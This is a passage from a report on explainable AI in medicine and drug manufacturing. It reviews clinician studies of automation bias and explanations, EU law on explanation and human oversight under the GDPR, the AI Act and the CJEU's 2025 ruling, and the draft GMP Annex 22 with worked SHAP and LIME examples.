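The first column still shows how strongly a wrong "normal" can affect experts, since these radiologists had almost never missed the same four cancers when they read the X-rays without AI.

### Adding an explanation to a good prediction

A fair test of an explanation compares AI with an explanation to AI without one. Many studies instead compare explained AI with no AI, which credits the explanation with the benefit of the prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added. The prediction improved accuracy significantly, but the further 0.8 points from the heat map could be due to chance. When the heat map led surgeons to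 change their answer, 31% of the changes were wrong.

Explanations also had little effect on prescribing. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Depending on the patient, each doctor saw no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI's dose, or an AI's dose with a list of the factors that had most influenced it. Compared with no advice, the AI's dose alone shifted fluid prescriptions by 90 millilitres an hour, and the dose with an explanation shifted them by 85.

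Sepsis has no agreed correct dose, so the experiment measured how much the AI influenced doctors' doses, not whether those doses were correct. An explanation could have helped doctors follow good doses and reject bad ones without changing the AI's overall influence, but the researchers could not check this without knowing which doses were good. Some doctors complained that the listed factors made no physiological sense. A strange factor may reflect a fault in the model or a real pattern that doctors have not noticed, and doctors cannot tell which from the list.

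The same paper describes two experiments that did use wrong advice. In one, only 10% of 50 family doctors correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In the other, explanations did not protect doctors from deliberately poor recommendations for psychiatric drugs.

### Insulin explanations that fit medical knowledge

Complaints about strange explanations tempt developers to make them more sensible. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, did this for a network that recommends insulin doses. Their method gives each factor, and each pair of factors, a score for how much it raised or lowered the dose. It chooses the scores that minimise

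mismatch with the network's doses + λ × conflict with medical rules.

If λ is zero, the scores only have to match the network. A larger λ favours scores that doctors find reasonable, even if they match the network less well. The rules change the explanation but leave the network as it was.

In one of the paper's examples, correcting the explanation may have hidden a fault in the network. A patient's insulin before lunch had gone down from 6 units to 3, and the blood sugar after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 millimoles per litre. A doctor would take this as a reason to give more insulin. The original explanation scored the combination as a reason to give less, so the team treated it as an error, and their added rule reversed the score. But the network may really have responded to the combination in the wrong direction, as the original explanation indicated. Rerunning the network with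 different values would help settle which explanation was right.

Eight clinicians tried the system on 40 cases. The dose chosen by a panel of specialists served as the standard.

| Help given | Average error (units of insulin) | Clinicians' confidence (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Explained advice was significantly better than no help, but not significantly better than the AI dose alone. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from junior clinicians. Senior clinicians became more confident, but their doses hardly improved.

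For ten cases, He and colleagues then kept the AI's dose but shuffled the explanation, attaching scores to the wrong factors without telling the clinicians. The system's benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for the juniors. The measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence, so part of the fall may reflect reasonable doubt about an explanation that made no sense. Even so, the result suggests that some clinicians read explanations and that a bad one can make good advice less useful.

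### What most studies measure

Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Of these, 34 explicitly measured decisions or accuracy and 33 measured trust. By a separate classification, 21 studies collected only expert impressions or survey answers, without testing whether explanations changed diagnoses. The split between studies of accuracy and studies of opinion is approximate because the two classifications overlap (34 and 21 add up to more than 51).

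| Outcome measured | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results for decisions overstate what explanations contribute, because they include the study of neurosurgeons, in which heat maps added almost nothing to the AI's prediction. The studies are also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of them at high risk of bias. The 51 studies do not include the Michigan experiment, which was far larger than any of them.

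The safety results matter most for the hypothesis about regulators, and only six studies measured them directly. In one of the six, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians went along with the program 86% of the time in a test that included deliberate errors. That paper uses the term "white box paradox" for persuasive explanations that create unwarranted trust, even in wrong advice. The review also cites an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without added numerical detail, did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions.

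In both the prescribing and the eye-tracking experiments, doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations did not match how they behaved, so doctors' opinions are a poor substitute for such tests.

Explanations can also raise satisfaction when the AI is wrong. Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, asked 80 students to play patients with stomach pain. A simulated program first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, which was reasonable on the evidence it had, then changed its diagnosis to coeliac disease after several weeks of failed treatment. Students who received reasons for each decision were more satisfied during the change than those who received none. That satisfaction has some value for a worried patient, but all the students received the same diagnoses, so the experiment could not show whether explanations led to better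 care.

### When explanations help

Explanations sometimes improve decisions, and they seem more likely to do so when a doctor can check them quickly. A radiologist can look inside a box and judge whether the spot is a tumour, whereas coloured bones make sense only to someone who suspects the model is using age. In the lung cancer experiment, when the AI was right, radiologists correctly flagged more cancers with boxes than without them, though practice may again have helped.

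Ud Din and colleagues cover three small studies of prostate scans in which the type of explanation seemed to matter. In one, ten radiologists rated heat maps and similar explanations poorly, mainly because the explanations marked the wrong places. In another, such explanations did not improve tumour detection. The third used explanations based on features that radiologists already look for, and its seven readers scored the scans more accurately. The studies also differed in other ways, so the type of explanation may not fully explain the difference in results.

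Making doctors weigh the evidence before they accept an answer may also help. In one study in the review, ten doctors saw the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and their accuracy improved. In another, 16 doctors saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. These were the only two of the six safety studies with positive results. Gaube and colleagues suggest the simpler step of giving AI advice only when a doctor asks for it, since doctors usually consult colleagues after forming a first impression. Similarly, radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial saw the AI's marks only after looking at the images without them.

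Training is a plausible remedy, but there is less evidence for it. Most of the Michigan participants did not know about demographic bias, and the experiment did not test whether teaching them about it would have helped. Gaube and colleagues propose letting doctors practise on cases chosen to show where a program succeeds and fails. This might teach them more than a general warning, because they would learn which patients need extra care. Experience also matters. Nagendran and colleagues cite a later chest X-ray study by Gaube's team in which explanations made non-specialists more accurate but did not help specialists.

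Explanations may be better suited to checking a model once than to checking it for every patient. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a program that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. A reviewer with time to examine the model can see that this prediction would fail if visiting habits changed. A doctor with one patient and a risk score is much less likely to spot the problem. The reviewer also has to find it only once, whereas doctors would have to catch it in every affected case.

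Some safeguards do not need an explanation. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared ways of dividing chest X-rays between doctors and a model that detects acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury. The best results came from having the model read each X-ray first and pass uncertain cases to doctors, which worked better than either the doctors or the model alone. This approach would not have protected patients from the Michigan team's biased models if those models gave wrong answers with high confidence, so a hospital would still have to test for bias.

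### From written cases to hospital wards

Written cases may make doctors look worse than they are. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, order another test, ask a colleague, or reconsider the diagnosis if antibiotics do not work. The Michigan participants had only a web page, and some may have taken less care than usual because no patient could come to harm. They were also younger than the average clinician and were not radiologists.

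Other features of the experiment may also have made doctors look better. Half of the AI cases came from a biased model, which gave participants an unusually good chance of noticing a problem. On a ward, a program might be right for weeks before it made a serious error, and doctors could have stopped checking by then. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, Rohan Khera of Yale University and colleagues write that time pressure is also likely to worsen automation bias.

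Nobody knows which of these effects is larger. Only four of the 51 studies in the 2026 review involved real or nearly real patients, and the reviewers found almost no evidence on patients' health. Nagendran and colleagues explain that conditions on a real ward are almost impossible to standardise, so an experiment there would need a very large sample. Samples that large seem possible in at least some fields, since the Swedish breast screening trial randomised more than 100,000 women. A similar trial could give every radiologist the same AI scores but show explanations for only half of the mammograms.

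## European law on explanation and human oversight

Patients in the European Union sometimes have a legal right to an explanation of an automated decision. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and protects people whose data an organisation uses. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, places duties on companies that make AI systems and on organisations that use them, such as hospitals.

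### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to step in. Automated decisions based on health data also need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

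Article 15 lets people ask whether an organisation has made such a decision about them. If it has, they are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

These rights depend on how much a human contributes. When a radiologist reads every mammogram, as in the Swedish screening trial, the decision is probably not "solely" automated. It probably would be if a clinic sent patients home whenever a program found nothing wrong. A harder case is a doctor who signs whatever the program recommends. In 2023 the EU's highest court treated a credit score as an automated decision where another company "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox. That case did not involve medicine, but by the same reasoning, a decision might still fall under Article 22 even if a doctor signs it.

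Genuine human review therefore removes the clearest duty to explain. The patient's protection then depends on how well the doctor catches the program's errors.

### The 2025 ruling on "meaningful information"

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the phrase in a case about a phone contract. An Austrian company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency later told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, so it did little to explain the refusal.

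In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so an organisation cannot simply send a formula or describe every step of the calculation. The organisation also cannot refuse to explain because its system is too complicated.

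The phrase "actually applied" is the closest these European rules come to requiring a faithful explanation. A convincing explanation of a different calculation would not meet that standard. If the Austrian court confirmed the discrepancy in CK's case, the agency would have to explain how the real assessment had produced its result.

The judges suggested that an explanation could, for example, tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Suppose a hospital lets a program decide on its own which patients get an urgent scan. The hospital tells a patient who was refused that the program considered her age, symptoms and blood tests, which sounds reasonable. It then reruns the program and finds that she would have got the scan if a different clinic had referred her. This shows that the program used the referring clinic as a shortcut, and it gives her grounds to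 contest the decision. The explanation is faithful as long as the hospital reruns the program itself and not a simplified copy.

The ruling gives less guidance on how to check an explanation. The Austrian court had pointed out that the right would be useless if organisations could give false information unnoticed. Its expert wanted CK to receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not adopt that list or specify another test. If an organisation objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary, adds that national law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. A patient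 who doubts an explanation must therefore usually rely on a court to check it.

### What the AI Act requires for medical devices

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if the EU's device regulations require an outside body to assess the device before sale. Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage.

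| Provision | Main requirement | Medical AI covered | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | Information about the logic, and limits on full automation | Significant decisions made solely by a program | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act Article 13 | Users can interpret the output, and instructions state accuracy and limitations | High-risk devices and Annex III uses | 2 August 2028 for devices, 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
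| AI Act Article 14 | People can oversee the system and override it | Same as Article 13 | Same as Article 13 |
| AI Act Article 86 | Explanation for a person affected by a decision | Annex III uses only | 2 August 2026 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the dates for Articles 13 and 14. It postponed the rules for Annex III uses by 16 months and those for devices by a year, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Devices on sale before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

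According to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, the European Parliament proposed a much larger change for medicine in March 2026. It wanted to move medical devices and the other products in their part of the Act to another part, where most of the Act does not apply directly. The final law moved only machinery, but it also requires the European Commission to specify by August 2027 where makers can skip parts of the Act because product law already gives equal protection. The Commission may limit Articles 13 and 14, among other provisions, and Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* names medical devices as one area where the two sets of rules overlap. Device makers therefore do not yet know exactly what they will have to do in 2028.

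Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The European Commission's *Article 86* limits this right to systems listed in Annex III, so a program that reads X-rays falls outside it unless its use is also on that list. AlgoSoc, a research programme, notes that the right matters only where the GDPR does not already provide a right to an explanation. Its present effect is unclear, because the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

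### Whether an explanation has to be accurate

None of the three AI Act provisions expressly requires an explanation to describe the model accurately. In the European Commission's *Article 13*, the word "correct" describes the instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable", so a maker whose device offers no explanations may have nothing to report there.

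The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to enable the people overseeing a system to "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account the interpretation tools available. This could indirectly require those tools to be faithful. A heat map that colours the lung when the model relied on a metal marker would lead a doctor to misinterpret the output, and a regulator could reasonably object to it on that ground. A maker could answer that "correctly interpret" means only understanding that a score of 0.8 is not an 80% chance of pneumonia. Until courts or technical standards settle the meaning, a maker could follow the Act without testing whether its heat maps are faithful.

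Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system. Makers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency, to disregard the system's output, and to stop the system safely. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that nobody has yet set a clear standard for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own bias, so compliance is hard to define. A maker could print a warning in the manual, but a doctor who is aware of automation bias can still follow wrong advice. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on makers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a hospital that gives a radiologist 60 scans an hour creates a risk that the maker cannot remove.

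### The lawmakers' reasons

The stated reasons for these rules fit poorly with the idea that intolerance of machine error led to demands for explanations. The CJEU said the GDPR right to an explanation helps people contest decisions, which would matter even if machines made fewer mistakes than humans. Article 14 addresses the risk that people will trust a system too much. The Digital Omnibus describes the high-risk rules as a response to bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, attacks and a lack of transparency, and does not suggest that machines should meet a lower error limit than people.

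Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), however, come very close to the hypothesis in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They write that many people blame opaque algorithms for users' distrust and slow uptake, and that lawmakers have moved towards requiring explanations as a result. But this is an observation by four scholars, who do not document any lawmaker's motives. The AI Act does aim to promote the uptake of "trustworthy" AI, which shows an interest in trust, but it does not show that lawmakers chose explanations to overcome an aversion to machine error.

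### The case against requiring explanations

Babic and colleagues think regulators should not make explanations a condition for selling medical AI. They mainly criticize a common post-hoc method that trains a simpler model to imitate the opaque one. To explain one patient's risk score, the software makes small changes to the patient's record, runs the opaque model on each version, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula might add one point of risk for each year of age. It may be roughly right for similar patients but badly wrong for others.

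A doctor who reads the formula may feel they understand the model when they understand only the imitation. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding". They add that a tiny change to an image can produce a very different explanation. An investigation into a harmful error could also go wrong if it relied on an explanation that only approximates what the model did. Requiring explanations could also push makers towards simpler and less accurate models. Babic and one of those colleagues, Cohen, later called such explanations "insincere-by-design" in a law article, *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* (2023).

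An explanation can be true without describing the whole model. For example, a patient could be told, "With a normal potassium result, this program would have put you in the low-risk group," and rerunning the program can confirm it. The CJEU suggested this kind of explanation, and Babic and colleagues similarly propose letting users see how the output changes with different inputs. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong, because if it matched the model completely, a hospital could use the explanation and discard the model. Her objection is sound for explanations meant to reproduce the whole model, but not for those that describe only the effect of changing an input.

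In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) accept that explanations can help people study how a model behaves in general, but doubt that they help with a single patient. A doctor who sees a highlighted kidney has to guess whether the model recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same place. The weak results for heat maps in experiments with wrong advice support this doubt. Ghassemi et al. would rather have makers validate models thoroughly on many groups of patients, but validation will miss a shortcut that works at every test hospital.

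Another argument against requiring explanations is that doctors already prescribe drugs such as lithium without fully understanding how they work. A convincing explanation can also support a bad treatment. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more tissue than other operations for breast cancer, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. On this view, a regulator who insists on explanations may reject software that works and too readily accept software that does not.

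The drug comparison is less convincing as an argument that doctors never need to understand their tools. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* that only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways that a trained person can control. Medical AI is more like an X-ray machine than a pill, because a model's accuracy can change sharply between hospitals, while an aspirin tablet works in much the same way in Stanford and Hanoi.

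### The case for explanations

Cinà and colleagues answer seven common criticisms of explainable AI. They accept that explanations can be wrong and that users misread them, but note that researchers also misuse p-values and nobody proposes abolishing significance testing. They see no need to choose between explaining a model and testing it, since explanations can improve testing by helping developers discard medically implausible models before a costly trial.

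Their answer to Ghassemi and colleagues depends on the type of data. Unlike a pixel, an entry in a health record means something on its own. If an explanation shows that a patient's weight and blood glucose raised a risk score, a doctor can consider whether that makes sense. This is an advantage over a heat map. However, the doctor is still judging plausibility, and even a clearly labelled factor can mislead. The dementia models described earlier assigned importance to tests that the patients had never had.

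Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the AI's reasoning. Scientists learn a lot from simplified models that are strictly false. Similarly, an approximate explanation can give a doctor what they call functional understanding, which is the ability to predict how the AI's answer would change with different inputs. They cite an experiment in which radiologists with heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than radiologists with only the AI's answer, and were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

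Those results show that explanations can help, but not that they usually do. DHInsights (2026) reports a newer study in which family doctors and lay people judged skin images, and explanations sometimes did more harm than good. Hatherley and colleagues call for more research on when explanations improve decisions. They also suggest ways to limit overconfidence, such as making doctors record their own judgement or wait 30 seconds before they see the AI's answer.

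Their defence works better for approximate explanations than for unfaithful ones. An approximation can help a doctor predict what a program will do, but a heat map that stays the same whatever the model has learned cannot. In an example from Hatherley and colleagues, a manager rejects a technical upgrade and blames the budget, but the real reason is fear that the upgrade would change the manager's own job. Lack of money may be a good reason to refuse, but the manager would still refuse if someone found the money. Similarly, if a patient relies on an unfaithful explanation, correcting the stated problem will not change the result.

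The two sides disagree less about law than about the value of explanations. Cinà and colleagues concede that explanation techniques may not be mature enough for guidelines to strictly require them. They suggest guidelines under which makers choose a technique and justify their choice. Babic and colleagues oppose a general requirement but make an exception for allocating scarce resources. If a program used predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they would want everyone to know the rules in advance, even if that made the program somewhat less accurate.

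That exception overlaps with the GDPR right, which covers significant decisions that an organisation leaves to a program. A patient refused dialysis needs to know what to contest, while a patient whose radiologist used a cancer detector mainly needs the diagnosis to be right. The argument against requiring explanations is therefore strongest for diagnostic devices and weakest for automated decisions about who receives care. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumer organisation BEUC, similarly argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

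A legal requirement to explain can fail if nobody checks the explanations. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) warns that explanation rules in Europe and the United States could become a "box-ticking" exercise. The risk seems greater under the AI Act than under the GDPR as the CJEU now reads it, because no provision of the AI Act expressly requires an explanation to reflect how the model works.

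### Models that are interpretable by construction

Rudin proposes using models that people can read instead of explaining opaque ones. A readable model can be a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a sum of points. As with MYCIN's rules, the steps that produce the answer are also its explanation.

An invented score for the risk of dying from pneumonia could be

points = 3 (if over 75) + 4 (if blood pressure is low) − 2 (if asthmatic).

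A doctor can immediately see that the score treats asthma as protective. In the training data, patients with asthma may well have died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The score would then be a fair forecast for patients who receive that care, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide who needs it. Researchers found this pattern in a real neural network for pneumonia. They preferred a more transparent model, although it was less accurate, because they could correct its weight for asthma.

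The formula shows that the weight is odd but not why, so someone still needs medical knowledge to interpret it, as MYCIN's users did. A sum of 2,000 terms is also transparent in principle, but no doctor could follow it in a clinic.

The accuracy a hospital would lose depends on the task. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score. Babic and colleagues agree that simple models can do well with a few meaningful measurements, but expect them to fall behind on images and genetic sequences. Rudin's solution therefore suits a risk score based on health records much better than a program that reads mammograms.

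A less accurate model can also lead to better care if doctors correct more of its mistakes. Suppose an opaque model is right for 92 of 100 patients, and doctors correct two of its eight errors. A readable model is right for 90, and doctors correct five of its ten errors. If doctors never overrule a right answer, the final result is correct for 94 patients with the opaque model and 95 with the readable one. Readable models do not guarantee more corrections, so a hospital would have to measure how many errors its doctors correct.

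European law does not require readable models. Article 13 of the AI Act calls for an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, which leaves the choice of model to the maker. Under the 2025 ruling, however, an organisation that fully automates a decision must explain what its system did, however complicated the system is. A readable model makes that much easier, which gives organisations a practical reason to prefer one for these decisions.

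### Whether machines should be more transparent than people

Hatherley and colleagues ask why an AI's explanations should meet a higher standard than a doctor's. They cite Zerilli and colleagues (2019) for the point that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement. Hospitals rely on those experts anyway. A radiologist who says that a shadow "looks malignant" may be responding to features they could not name.

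This argument for equal treatment works well for advice that doctors can check against other evidence. Cinà and colleagues nevertheless think that AI needs more oversight than other medical tools because it can be biased against certain groups, become unreliable when the data change, or depend on spurious correlations, and because hospitals can adopt it very quickly. People can be biased too, so the stronger reason is that a program repeats its faults in every hospital that uses it. Even someone who would allow the program as many errors as a doctor therefore has reason to want more information about how it works.

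A program's explanation is also easier to test than a person's. A hospital can rerun a program with one fact changed, but a doctor judging the changed case will remember the first one. Requiring this test only of machines is reasonable, since it takes little effort and can reveal faults that would otherwise spread. A demand for a full account of a program's millions of calculations would be much harder to justify, because no doctor could give such an account of their own thinking and no patient could use it.

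## The draft European rules for AI in drug manufacturing

The AI Act does not specify how the maker of an AI system should explain its output, but a draft rule for European drug factories names three kinds of explanation (SHAP, LIME and heat maps). It also requires someone to review the results before a factory uses a model for critical work. The draft therefore shows what regulators would accept as a good explanation.

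The draft rules are in Annex 22, a new part of the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards that drug factories must meet. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international association of drug inspectorates, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. The public consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. Factories outside the EU must also follow the guide if they export to Europe.

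The July 2025 draft, available as PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers models that learn from data and directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. One example would be a program that checks vials of an injectable drug for stray particles. The models must be static, meaning they stop learning once in use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output.

### As good as the process it replaces

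Clause 4.3 requires a model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. If a factory's inspectors catch 88 of every 100 defective vials and wrongly reject 2 of every 100 good ones, a model with the same figures could pass.

This is strong evidence against the idea that regulators hold machines to a stricter standard than people. The Swedish doctors and patients who wanted AI to outperform a nurse asked for more than these inspectors do. Parity is only a minimum, and the expert who sets the criteria could demand that the model catch 95, but the draft doesn't require it.

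To apply the clause, a factory has to know how often its staff make mistakes. Drapeau (2026) says in a trade column, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, that most organisations have never measured this. Measuring it would also help a factory avoid an unrealistic target like the one MYCIN's builders set. The factory could test its inspectors and the model on the same set of vials with known defects.

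The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry body, said in its comments on the draft that AI may change a process so much that it cannot be compared directly with the old one. ISPE (2025) therefore suggested comparing the model with the specific procedure or test it replaces.

### How SHAP and LIME work

Section 8 of the draft requires the system to record which features of the test data contributed to a decision, such as rejecting a vial. Where applicable, the factory should use feature attribution methods, such as SHAP or LIME, or visual tools, such as heat maps.

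SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, builds on a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the team and the model's score as the winnings.

Suppose a machine spins each vial, stops it and films the liquid. An invented model then scores how likely the vial is to be defective, using two features. Feature A is a dark spot, which could be a harmless scratch on the glass. Feature B is movement after the vial has stopped, which could be an air bubble. A dark spot that moves is probably a particle, so the model gives that combination a high score:

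- 0.1 with neither feature
- 0.5 with A only
- 0.3 with B only
- 0.9 with both

A vial with both the dark spot and the movement scores 0.8 more than a clean one. The dark spot adds 0.4 if it is counted first but 0.6 if it is counted after the movement, so SHAP averages its contribution over every possible order.

| Order | Added by the dark spot (A) | Added by movement (B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
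| B, then A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The general formula for the share of a feature *i* is

share of *i* = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of features, S is a group of features that does not include *i*, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are present. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With two features, this fraction is always ½, so the dark spot's share is ½ (0.5 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5.

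The shares always add up to the difference being explained, in this case 0.8. The calculation grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features form more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations. It imitates the model around a single case with a simple formula, which is the approach that Babic and colleagues criticised. For this vial, LIME could make copies without the spot, without the movement and without either, run the model on them, and fit

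score ≈ constant + a × spot + b × movement.

Copies that are more like the real vial get more weight in the fit. If each missing feature halves a copy's weight, the fit gives 0.53 for the spot and 0.33 for movement. If all copies count equally, it gives 0.5 and 0.3, the same as SHAP. Neither version fits perfectly, because a simple sum cannot represent the extra amount the model adds to the score when both features are present. With unequal weights, the formula predicts a score of 0.01 for a clean vial, but the model's actual score is 0.1.

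### Different shares for the same vial

SHAP's results also depend on choices that a reviewer may never see. In each row below, the model treats the vial the same way and scores it 0.9.

| Setup | Share of the dark spot | Share of movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison with a clean vial | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Comparison with a vial that has bubbles | 0.6 | 0 |
| Two cameras record the spot separately | 0.23 for each camera | 0.33 |

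The second row changes the baseline, the reference case that supplies a substitute value when SHAP removes a feature. If the reference vial has moving bubbles, SHAP replaces movement with movement and the score stays the same, so SHAP attributes none of the score to movement. Either baseline is legitimate, depending on whether the reader wants to know why this vial looks worse than a clean vial or why it looks worse than a vial with bubbles.

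The third row shows the effect of correlated features. Two cameras now detect the same spot, and the model responds the same way whether one or both detect it, so the two split the credit. A reviewer reading a ranked list would now see movement ranked first, though the spot still matters more to the model.

Some versions of SHAP can even credit a feature that the model ignores, if it is correlated with one the model uses. These versions replace a missing feature with a value that fits the remaining ones. If spots and movement always occurred together in the factory's data, they would fill in a spot whenever there was movement. They would then give both features equal credit even if the model used only the spot. Other versions ignore the correlation, but they may run the model on combinations that never occur in real vials.

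A developer can also game attributions, so that they look acceptable while the model relies on something else.

The draft does not specify which baseline to use or how to handle correlated features. Two factories could therefore apply section 8 to the same model and give their reviewers different lists of features.

### Relevant and appropriate features

Clause 8.2 requires a review of the recorded features before anyone approves the test results, to make sure that the model relies on "relevant and appropriate features". The reviewer judges whether the features are plausible, but no clause requires the factory to check that the attribution is faithful, for example by deleting the highlighted area and rerunning the model. A reviewer might approve a heat map centred on a dark spot even if the method highlights dark spots regardless of what the model uses. This supports the hypothesis's claim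 that regulators settle for plausible explanations.

However, the review takes place during testing, when experts can look for patterns across many vials. Suppose staff filmed the defective training vials against a grey background and the good ones against a white one, and the model learned to tell them apart by the background. If the heat map was faithful, the reviewers could notice this and reject the model before it inspected any vials for sale. An implausible map counts against the model under clause 8.2, whereas in the framework that the FDA researchers proposed for medical devices, it could lead a developer to drop the map and keep the model.

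The feature review is in addition to detailed accuracy testing. The test data must cover common and rare variations, and the developers must not have used any of it to build the model. The final test generally must not reuse physical objects from training, so a model cannot pass by recognising individual vials. These checks would still miss the background shortcut if staff filmed the test vials in the same way as the training vials, and the factory would then depend on a faithful heat map to detect it.

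Even a faithful attribution can mislead reviewers about how a model will perform elsewhere. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company's tool for rating the risk of manufacturing problems. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it gave weight to words such as "sterile". The company then used it at a packaging site, where reports rarely contained those words, and it rated every problem there as low or medium risk, including some that should have been rated high.

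Quality staff had approved each rating, and each looked reasonable on its own. Reviewers found the fault only when they compared several months of ratings by site. A review of features at the original site might well have approved the word "sterile", since it is relevant there. A better safeguard would have been the draft's requirement to monitor whether new inputs still resemble the data the model was meant for.

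The Commission's stated reasons for the annex are to support innovation, harmonise rules, and protect product quality and patients. Distrust of machine error is not among them. Clause 8.2 concerns whether the model works for the right reasons, not how many errors it makes.

### Undecided results and human review

Section 9 uses confidence scores, rather than explanations, to deal with uncertainty. During testing, the system should record a confidence score for each result where applicable. The model also needs a threshold so that it answers only when suitable. If confidence is very low, the factory should consider having the model return "undecided".

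For example, a factory could accept vials that score below 0.2, reject those above 0.8 and send the rest to an inspector. A vial with only a dark spot scores 0.5, and the inspector can check whether the spot is a scratch. If 3% of 100,000 vials fell between the thresholds, inspectors would examine 3,000. They would not see confident mistakes, such as a defective vial that scores below 0.2.

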